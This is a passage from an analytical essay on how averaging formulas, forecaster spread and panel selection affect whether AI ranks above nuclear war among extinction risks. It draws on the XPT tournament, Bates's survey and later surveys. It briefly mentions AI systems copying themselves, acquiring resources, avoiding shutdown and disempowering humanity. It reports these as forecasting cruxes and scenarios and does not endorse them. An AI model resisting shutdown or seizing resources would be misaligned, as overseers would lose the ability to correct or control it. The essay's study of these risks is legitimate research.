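- The geometric mean collapses. Any number multiplied by zero is zero, so AI and nuclear war tie at exactly zero, and the other 150 or so people might as well not have answered.
- The mean barely moves. AI falls to 0.115% and nuclear war to 0.0195%, and AI's lead stays at about 6 to 1.
- The median shifts down by three or four places in the sorted list for AI and by five for nuclear war.

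Keeping these people in a geometric mean requires replacing their zeros with a small number, and the result depends on the number chosen. With one in ten trillion a year, AI's geometric mean drops to 0.0023% and nuclear war's to 0.0003%, which widens AI's lead to nearly 8 to 1. Smaller replacements would widen it further, because more people wrote zero for nuclear war than for AI. Leaving the zeros out therefore slightly understates AI's lead.

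Larger changes to the answers distort the results more. In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% ended up more certain than one who wrote 100%. That was tolerable in a survey where most answers were between 10% and 90%. In the XPT, the same change would have given the people least worried about nuclear war a figure ten times the median, making them some of the most worried.

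### The dispute over the best formula

Forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly on practical grounds. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared formulas using 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median. After Sevilla's recommendation, a commenter tested the formulas on about 850 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, scoring them by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122.

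Those gaps are small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of formula, since without that weighting the geometric mean of odds scored only 0.130.

Sevilla also argues that the geometric mean of odds handles new evidence consistently. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by some factor. If everyone agrees that a discovery doubles the odds of disaster, the geometric mean of their odds also doubles, so the group gets the same result whether it pools its forecasts before or after accounting for the discovery. This isn't true of the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. If two people at 1% and 50% each double their odds, their mean rises from 25.5% to 34.3%, which increases the implied odds by only about half.

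The mean also barely changes when a well-informed low answer gets even lower. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider says 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 1.04% to 0.33%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean instead. (Averaging log odds, the logarithms of the odds, is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.) The post imagines two experts who put an event at 10% and 1%, and a listener who knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. In a later exchange with Sevilla, the post's author suggested a mundane reason for the good test scores of the geometric mean of odds. It gives more extreme results than the mean, and the forecasters in those tests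 were underconfident, so anything that pushed their answers towards 0 or 100% would have helped. The author also considered the property Sevilla admired a fault, because evidence should change how much we trust each expert as well as what each expert believes.

Satopää and colleagues got their best results by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which forecasters call extremizing. Applying the same power to every risk can't change which ranks first, but it widens the gaps between them. With a power of 1.5, AI's 6-to-1 lead over nuclear war in the XPT, calculated with the geometric mean, becomes about 14 to 1.

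Ord defended the arithmetic mean for decisions in which the stakes scale with the probability. In one example, two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One says there is a 50% chance that it will collapse tonight, and the other says the chance is 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 1 in 3 million, which is low enough to justify staying, but hardly anyone would stay. If you don't know which surveyor is competent, one confident reassurance shouldn't cancel a serious warning. The same applies to deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe.

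Sevilla accepts much of this. He also recommends the mean when the forecasts come from rival models and only one of the models can be right. He reserves the geometric mean of odds for forecasts from people who have each considered everything. The XPT forecasts fit neither description neatly. Some of the disagreement about AI looks like a clash of models, because people who expect very capable AI systems this century picture a different world from people who don't. But the participants had also spent months reading each other's arguments, and could have hedged.

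The argument for the median is more modest. The median can handle zeros and absurd answers without anyone having to decide which answers are absurd, and if everyone in an odd-sized group distorts their answers in the same way, the order of the medians doesn't change. The XPT's organisers used medians for their headline figures. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved, the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation. This result supports pooling forecasts but is only weak evidence for the median in particular, since other ways of pooling might have done as well.

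None of these tests involved probabilities like the ones in dispute. The Metaculus forecasts ran from 1% to 99%, whereas more than half of the XPT's forecasts for nuclear extinction were below 1%. Ord also showed that no formula can be right in general. For example, three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the first two are asked privately how likely the third is to hold the highest card. If both say 50%, neither has the king, because whoever had it would say 0%. The third player must therefore have it, so the right answer is 100%, but any average of the two answers is 50%.

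### "Dissolving" AI risk

The most ambitious use of the geometric mean on this subject is in an essay by Bates. He entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Bates surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, about six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI system to cause a catastrophe. The questions assumed that somebody builds AI advanced enough to be dangerous.

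| Step, given all the earlier ones | Survey's combined answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The system meets circumstances that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
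| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six (the product) | 18.7% |

Bates then drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. Their geometric mean, calculated from odds, was 1.6%.

The results cluster at the low end because the answers are multiplied, so a high answer can't make up for a low one. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that result.

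The method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations in such a large universe. They pointed out that the average number of civilisations can be huge even if there is a good chance that there are none. If ten billion civilisations and zero are equally likely, the average is five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising.

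Critics replied that the analogy fails because the quantity being estimated for AI is already a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%. One critic noted that 7.6% of the simulated results were above 35%. If those are real possibilities with those chances, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, which is more than the supposed total of 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%.

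This objection seems to rule out 1.6% as an estimate of the risk. When the draws for each step are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the overall probability. (The fall from 18.7% to 9.65% seems to come from how the answers for each of the six steps were combined. A commenter noticed that the combined answers were geometric means of odds, which were higher than ordinary means would have been.) Bates had never put much weight on the 1.6% and cared more about the finding that the risk may well be either very low or very high, which the objection doesn't affect.

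The random draws also combine different people's answers, such as one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment. If the same people tended to give high answers at every step, mixing their answers with other people's would make the mean of the products too low. Sevilla thought it would have been better to calculate each respondent's total first and then combine the totals. Other critics objected to the chain of steps itself, because a model with six separate routes to disaster would tend to produce a high number instead of a low one.

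Bates applied this method only to AI, so ranking the result against the other risks in Ord's table also mixes formulas. The survey assumed that advanced AI arrives, while Ord gives that a 50% chance, so the survey's results should be halved for the comparison. The mean then becomes 4.8% and the geometric mean 0.8%. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 3.3%, so AI ranks first by the mean and second by the geometric mean. But an engineered pandemic that ends humanity's future also requires several things to go wrong, so the geometric mean of simulated pandemic risks would probably be well below 3.3% too.

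### How many people rank AI first

These formulas all combine the answers about each risk separately, then compare the results. Comparing each person's answers first and then counting is a more direct way to find which risk people think is most likely. For AI and nuclear war, the within-person share is the number of people who rated AI as more likely than nuclear war, divided by the number who answered both questions, with ties reported separately.

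In the invented example, this share is one in five. It is the same whether Person 5 says 2% or 99%, and zeros cause a problem only if someone gives zero to both risks.

The median and the within-person share (the proportion of people who rate one risk above another) can give different rankings. Suppose three people estimate the existential risk from AI at 1%, 3% and 10%, and from nuclear war at 2%, 4% and 2%, respectively. The median is higher for AI, at 3% against 2%, but two of the three people rate nuclear war as the greater risk.

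The XPT could supply the share of forecasters who rate AI above nuclear war, because the same people forecast both risks and their individual answers are public. Grilo reports only separate statistics for each risk, which aren't enough to determine that share. The half of the sample that gave AI more than about 1% might also have given nuclear war its highest figures. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasts for different risks were correlated. If that correlation were perfect, each person would have the same rank for both risks, and the median forecaster would put AI ten times as high as nuclear war, as would many of the people ranked nearby. It therefore seems likely that a majority rate AI as the greater extinction risk. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' medians suggest the opposite, since they are higher for nuclear war than for AI.

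For the public, we can count directly how many people rank AI first, because Rethink Priorities asked each respondent to choose a single top risk. Only 4% of Americans chose AI, and that figure involves no averaging of probabilities.

Counting how many people rank one risk above another ignores the size of the gap between the risks. A person who puts AI at 0.11% and nuclear war at 0.1% counts as much as one who puts them at 40% and 1%. With three or more risks, counting pairs also may not produce an overall ranking. Suppose one person ranks AI above nuclear war above pandemics, a second ranks nuclear war above pandemics above AI, and a third ranks pandemics above AI above nuclear war. Then two of the three rank AI above nuclear war, two rank nuclear war above pandemics, and two rank pandemics above AI.

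## Why AI estimates are spread so widely

The XPT's figure for extinction from AI changed by a factor of up to 22 with the averaging formula, but it can change by a factor of almost half a million with the forecaster. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, concludes from such numbers that a forecaster's optimism affects the estimate much more than the formula does. With a spread that wide, AI may not have a definite place in the ranking.

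### How wide the spread is

Among the non-zero forecasts, in yearly terms, the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the 5th for AI, 66,500 times for natural hazards other than disease, and 5,760 times for nuclear war. AI's spread is therefore the widest, about 85 times that of nuclear war but only about 7 times that of natural hazards. Converting the yearly risks back into risks by 2100 gives these figures:

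| Extinction by 2100 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.00009% | 1% | 37% | 390,000 | 37 |
| Nuclear war | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | 5,600 | 4 |
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.000015% | 0.005% | 1% | 66,000 | 1 |
| Any cause | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% | 49,000 | 49 |

How much people disagree depends on whether the spread is measured as a ratio or in percentage points, as the last two columns show. By ratio, people disagree more than ten times as much about natural hazards as about nuclear war. In percentage points, they disagree about a quarter as much, because nearly everyone puts the risk from natural hazards between zero and 1%. An increase from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million is larger as a ratio than an increase from 1% to 37%, but only the second is likely to change anyone's plans.

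The choice of measure also affects where experts and superforecasters seem to disagree most. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the gap between them in percentage points was widest for AI. The ratio between their extinction estimates was much larger for engineered pathogens, at a factor of 100 compared with 8 for AI. Ratios are more useful for comparing one risk's lead over another, and percentage points for estimating expected harm.

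Most of the extra spread in AI estimates lies below the median. In yearly terms, the 95th percentile is 46 times the median for AI and 40 times for nuclear war, so the more worried half of the forecasters disagree about as much about AI as about nuclear war. But the median is about 10,700 times the 5th percentile for AI, and only 143 times for nuclear war. The people who think extinction from AI is very unlikely disagree widely about how unlikely it is, perhaps partly because people have trouble with tiny numbers.

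At the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers, the order reverses, and the estimate for nuclear war is about seven times the estimate for AI. A plausible reason is that sceptics can doubt that dangerous AI systems will ever exist, whereas nuclear warheads already exist. The reversal depends on a few respondents, however. Each 5th percentile falls between the eighth- and ninth-lowest non-zero answers, and Grilo had left out ten zeros for nuclear war and seven for AI. With the zeros included, the 5th percentile is exactly zero for nuclear war and slightly above zero for AI, so the reversal disappears. Nuclear war's spread then becomes infinite, so AI's is the widest only among non-zero answers.

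### Two months of argument between sceptics and the concerned

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person follow-up to the XPT, which looked for the source of the disagreement about AI. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find them.

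Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. In April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

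The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react. The final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics. The highest sceptic forecast was therefore 20,000 times the lowest, while the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics' median.

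Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, because some participants still felt misunderstood and people may be able to summarise a view without fully understanding it.

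Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much either. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change people's minds. The participants made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

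Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a typical pair, a concerned participant and a sceptic, whose estimates started 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. A no would narrow it to about 19 points. Both thought a no was more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink by about 5%. Other popular topics were even less useful. For example, whether the US economy would grow by more than 4% a year made no difference to the median participant on either side.

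One question would push the groups further apart. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of AI risk, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' median would not change. Each side expected to learn most if people who already shared its views changed their minds.

These conditional forecasts are unstable, though. The concerned participants forecast what they would think if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour.

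Questions about the longer term revealed much more:

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |
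| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Both sides expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. The concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, and thought it could act in the physical world without robots, through people and computer networks.

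They also disagreed about what goals such systems would pursue. The concerned side relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but wanted to observe it before treating it as likely.

The size of the gap also depends on the outcome being estimated. The concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptical group's for existential catastrophe, 32 times for the death of 60% of humanity, and less than 5 times for the broad set of bad outcomes by 2100. Doubts about whether an AI system could kill the last survivors therefore explain part of the gap, but the 32-fold difference is for an outcome where those doubts don't apply. Different readings of the question can't explain much here, because everyone had the same written definition. They probably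 explain more of the variation between published tables, which often use different definitions or none.

The dispute was mostly about AI systems acting on their own. For extinction caused intentionally by an AI system, the concerned group's median was 12% and the other group's was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction caused by people deliberately using AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a 17-fold difference. A table that counts only malicious use, the danger the Lancet Commission named, would therefore have a much less disputed AI estimate, and a much lower one if the concerned group is right.

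The project had no forecasts for nuclear war or pandemics, so it can't show how either side would rank the risks. The sceptics' 0.12% for AI is higher than the 0.074% that the XPT superforecasters gave for extinction from nuclear war, though the comparison is rough because the sceptics' definition also included permanent collapse. Even people the institute chose for their low AI forecasts, then, might not put AI below nuclear war. Several of them didn't find their forecasts reassuring, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

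### Base rates, long chains and general pessimism

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. No AI system is known to have wiped out a species, so they have to choose what counts as similar. The sceptics in the collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which made extinction seem the extraordinary claim. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, including the large mammals that died out on most continents. They therefore thought it would be extraordinary for humanity to survive alongside something more intelligent.

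A shortage of base rates can't fully explain the spread, because natural hazards have the longest record of any risk in Grilo's data, yet their estimates vary more widely than those for nuclear war. Ord's argument from humanity's survival limits the natural risk to about 1 in 2,000 per century, but the 95th percentile estimate for natural hazards is 1% by 2100, about 20 times higher. Many forecasters either didn't use the record or didn't accept the argument.

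Long chains of reasoning can turn moderate disagreements into huge ones. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and two people estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have happened. If one person gives each step a 33% chance and the other gives each a 76% chance, they differ by little more than a factor of two at each step, but their overall estimates are 0.13% and 19%. Those are close to the two groups' final medians. Multiplication also helps to explain why the AI estimates, like the results of Bates's simulation, extend so far downwards.

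The sceptics did reason this way, and three of them named the number of steps as their main disagreement with the other side. But a concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out that the same arithmetic can start from the opposite assumption. If survival requires three things to go right and each has a 70% chance, humanity has a 34% chance of surviving. Teshi called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Both are arithmetically valid, so the choice depends on what someone thinks would happen if nobody did anything special.

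Some of the disagreement might come from using one number to express both how likely a catastrophe is and how much the expert doesn't know. Lohn imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, but going by the visible sides alone, it is one in three. Lohn suggests asking experts separately for the strength of their evidence for a catastrophe (C), the strength of their evidence against it (N) and their ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. The implied probability is C ÷ (C + N).

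| | Evidence for, C | Evidence against, N | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In Lohn's example, both people find the case for catastrophe equally weak, yet their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because the concerned person has much less evidence that things will be fine. The same thing could have happened in the collaboration, but it probably didn't. Lohn also notes that the participants' arguments point to real differences in evidence, with the concerned group impressed by the fate of less intelligent species and the sceptics by how slowly things tend to change.

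General pessimism, which isn't specific to AI, is another possible explanation. It would account for the correlation between people's XPT forecasts for different risks. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested that personality might be responsible and proposed testing the participants. There is no data yet to support the commenter's two guesses, that anxious people start with a strong sense that the world is dangerous and that people open to unusual ideas take arguments about extinction more seriously.

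Pessimism of this kind can explain only part of AI's extra spread. The 5th and 95th percentiles are about 5.7 powers of ten apart for AI and 3.8 for nuclear war. Suppose pessimism raises both answers by the same number of powers of ten and is independent of everything else that divides people about AI, so that the variances add. Then even if pessimism explained all the disagreement about nuclear war, it would explain only (3.8 ÷ 5.7)², or about 44%, of the variance for AI. The share could be higher if pessimism affects AI forecasts more, as it would if a pessimist gave a higher number at every step of a longer chain.

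Correlated pessimism leaves each person's ranking alone, whereas disagreements about timelines and AI systems' goals can change it.

### What the spread means for the ranking

People draw at least three conclusions from the spread, and each is right only under certain conditions.

Wide disagreement is a good reason to distrust any individual estimate of AI risk, but it doesn't by itself justify a lower one. If forecasters differ by a factor of 390,000, most of them must be badly wrong, and that could include the person who says 1 in a million as easily as the person who says 37%. Distrusting a panel means giving more weight to what you would have believed without it, so it lowers your estimate only if you already thought the risk was lower than the panel did. Suppose a panel says 5% and you trust it only halfway. If you would otherwise have said 0.1%, you end up at about 2.6%, but if you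 would otherwise have said 20%, you end up at 12.5%.

A wide spread among individuals also doesn't mean that the group's median is equally uncertain. For extinction from all causes, individual XPT forecasts differed by a factor of about 50,000, but the upper end of the organisers' 95% confidence interval for the median was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Random errors mostly cancel in a large group. Shared errors don't cancel, and they don't widen the spread either, so forecasters who all relied on the same wrong assumption could agree closely and still be far off.

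Shared errors are where a discount could change the order. The optimizer's curse, the tendency of the most uncertain estimates to rise to the top of a ranking, suggests pulling each estimate towards a typical value. On a logarithmic scale, the usual correction is

adjusted = m + (x − m) × T² ÷ (T² + E²),

where x is the estimate, m is the typical value, T is how much true risks vary and E is the likely error. Take a typical man-made risk of 0.01%, with true risks varying by about one power of ten. If the AI median of 1% could easily be wrong by one and a half powers of ten and the nuclear median of 0.1% by only half of one, the adjusted figures are about 0.04% for AI and 0.06% for nuclear war, and AI loses first place. If both medians are equally error-prone, the order can't change. The discount is therefore valid when there is a separate reason to think that forecasters share a larger error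 about AI.

There is also a case for distrusting all the figures. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk look reliable, partly because there is no good data on how well people forecast the distant future. The post sought forecasts especially for risks other than AI, such as nuclear winter. Its argument weakens confidence in every estimate in the table, so it gives no particular reason to rank AI lower.

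The highest estimates also dominate the expected risk when it is calculated as an ordinary mean. Eight forecasters put extinction from AI at 37% or more. They make up about 5% of those who gave a non-zero answer, so they add at least 1.9 percentage points to AI's mean, which is more than the entire mean for nuclear war. If a sceptic's forecast changes from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion, it multiplies the spread of AI estimates but barely changes the expected risk.

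How much weight those eight people should get depends on why they gave such high answers. If they thought carefully about them, even a 1-in-370 chance that 37% is right adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimated risk, as much as the median forecast for nuclear war. If some of them wrote 50% to mean "no idea", their answers deserve much less weight. The same standard has to apply to every risk. Forecasts for nuclear war also have a high tail, but their 95th percentile is 4%, so AI stays well ahead when both tails get equal weight.

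Forecasters can agree completely on which risk is larger even when the ranges of their estimates overlap, so overlap alone doesn't make the order undefined. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, forecasts run from 0.00009% to 37% for AI and from 0.0007% to 4% for nuclear war, and anyone can therefore get either order by choosing the right two forecasters. But suppose three people put AI at 0.01%, 1% and 30%, and nuclear war at 0.001%, 0.1% and 3%, respectively. The ranges overlap widely, yet all three put AI ten times higher than nuclear war.

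Smooth curves through the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles give a rough estimate of how many XPT forecasters ranked AI above nuclear war. The share is about 65% if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, and about 80% if each person had the same percentile rank on both, with only the most optimistic fifth putting nuclear war first. The answers were correlated, so the true share probably lies between those figures, which would mean a clear majority ranked AI higher and a substantial minority did not.

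If AI's figure were higher at every percentile, the median, mean and geometric mean would all necessarily rank it first. But the order reverses among the lowest non-zero answers, so the result for extinction depends slightly on the averaging rule, even though these three agree. The order is undefined when a panel splits about evenly, or when reasonable rules give different orders and there is no reason to prefer one. That could easily be the case for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, where the superforecasters' medians for AI and nuclear war are close together.

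## Who produces the rankings and how selection could shape them

When a panel is split over which risk is larger, its ranking depends on who is on it. In the XPT, the experts put AI first for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, while the superforecasters put nuclear war first. According to the organisers, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

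Meetup attendance is a loose measure of belonging to a community, because it treats someone who went once the same as someone who has worked in the field for ten years. But people close to this community also produce most of the published tables, so AI's top ranking could partly reflect who makes the estimates.

### Five points where selection can act

Selection distorts a ranking when people's beliefs about the risks affect whether anyone hears their estimates. This can happen when people choose a field, organisers invite participants, participants decide whether to answer, someone decides to publish a table, or a community develops and passes on arguments.

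AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, says in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to go into AI research, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on building it. In a collection of public predictions, the median person working on human-level AI expected it about two decades sooner than the median other AI researcher. AI Impacts concedes that those working on human-level AI may expect it sooner because they know more.

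That evidence is about dates, but beliefs about danger could sort people in the same way. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason to work on AI safety and a reason not to build AI systems. This sorting biases the results only if surveys target some groups more often than others, and 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI researchers.

The XPT illustrates how invitations can affect who makes the forecasts. Its organisers reached some of the experts through blogs and Twitter. One call for applicants, *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked people to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Hundreds applied, and the organisers chose 80 for their expertise. There is no sign that they selected for opinions, but a nuclear strategist who never reads that forum was less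 likely to hear about the tournament. AI specialists outnumbered nuclear specialists by nearly three to one.

The best evidence on who chooses to answer comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which only 15% of those invited took. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. Most of these traits had little connection with people's forecasts, but public records can't show whether non-respondents were more or less worried about AI.

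Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, while those who had thought little gave 5%. If those who had thought a lot were more likely to answer, they could have raised the overall median, but probably not by much. A different team surveyed researchers from two of the same conferences in 2019 and got a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in Grace and colleagues' surveys. The estimate therefore varies somewhat even among people with similar jobs.

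Publishing a table takes more effort than answering a survey, so selection should be stronger among people who publish tables. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and those who expect it later may not. A reader who collects predictions from the books will conclude that everyone expects AI early. Similarly, someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction has little reason to write a book ranking existential risks. AI Impacts expects less of this bias in surveys, because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people mostly decide to take part before they see the questions. It estimated that public statements put human-level AI less than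 a decade earlier than surveys did, so the bias may be modest, at least for dates. Copying estimates from one table to another also makes a few published estimates look like many.

The last kind of selection affects which arguments people hear. Members of Samotsvety, the forecasting group that put the risk of an AI takeover at 25%, have discussed a comparison with Christian apologetics. Many more people spend their careers defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defence will often seem better prepared, whether or not it is correct. With AI, someone whose first reaction is that the danger is nonsense will probably do something else rather than spend years developing the best case against it. A newcomer with a single objection then meets people who have answered it many times.

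This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that one side wins every argument, but it doesn't show which side is right, since biologists also have better-rehearsed arguments than creationists. The Samotsvety member who set out this concern at length still put the risk from AI at about 10%. The concern matters for the ranking only if arguments about AI have faced less opposition than arguments about nuclear war or pandemics.

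### Whether studying the subject causes concern

A believer in AI risk can explain the same pattern without assuming any bias. Perhaps people who study the subject become worried because the arguments are good, and most sceptics have never looked at them closely.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents who rated themselves more familiar with instrumental convergence, an idea from AI safety, tended to agree less that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI (a correlation of −0.23). The survey also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the respondents who said they knew the term well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off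 a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Safety researchers alone could be producing much of this correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, knew the terms well, and gave an average agreement of 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could argue by the same reasoning that concern comes from not understanding the technology.

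A correlation can't separate learning from selection because both can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds this:

| | Worried about AI | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Have studied AI safety | 100 | 40 |
| Have not studied it | 100 | 760 |

In one possible history, 200 out of 1,000 people were worried from the start. Half of them went on to study AI safety, compared with 5% of the other 800, and nobody changed their mind. In another, about 12% of people were worried at first, whether or not they would later study AI safety, and studying it raised the share to 71% among those who did. The survey results are the same in both histories, but studying had no effect in the first and a large effect in the second.

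Asking the same people before and after they study would separate the two histories. In the first, the 100 worried students would already have been worried at the start. Kestin and Soares used this design at the Harvard talk in March 2026, where 89 of about 180 attendees answered the same questions before and after. The median answer for extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The less people already knew about the subject, the more they tended to move:

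| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Hearing the arguments therefore seems to worry some newcomers. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree. The speaker, Soares, also co-wrote the study.

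The rise was also less than a fifth of the gap that existed before the talk, when the audience's mean was already 34 points above the AI researchers' 16.2%. The different wording of the two questions probably explains some of that gap, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some too. On an identically worded question, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 people in the audience were undergraduates, so this comparison is imperfect too, but it suggests that the people who came were far more worried than many others at the same university.

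Attendees who knew a lot about AI risk did not start with higher estimates than those who knew little. This seems to be evidence against the idea that studying AI risk makes people more worried, but selection could also explain it. People who have read a lot about the subject might attend out of interest, while those who have read almost nothing may attend only if they are already worried. The two groups of attendees could then have similar estimates even if people who know more about AI risk are more worried in the population as a whole.

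Field kept people from choosing their own exposure by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a statistically significant effect on people's views. Only 87 respondents got beyond this part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each reading also took less than five minutes, which makes it a poor test of how months of study would affect someone's views.

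The XPT participants had much more time, but Karger and colleagues found that months of debate hardly moved either side. The sceptics in the follow-up study changed just as little, though the organisers had chosen them for their low forecasts, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Together with the Harvard results, this suggests that hearing the arguments raises concern among newcomers but has little effect on people who have already formed a view. If so, exposure to them could explain how some people first became worried, but probably not why well-informed people still disagree.

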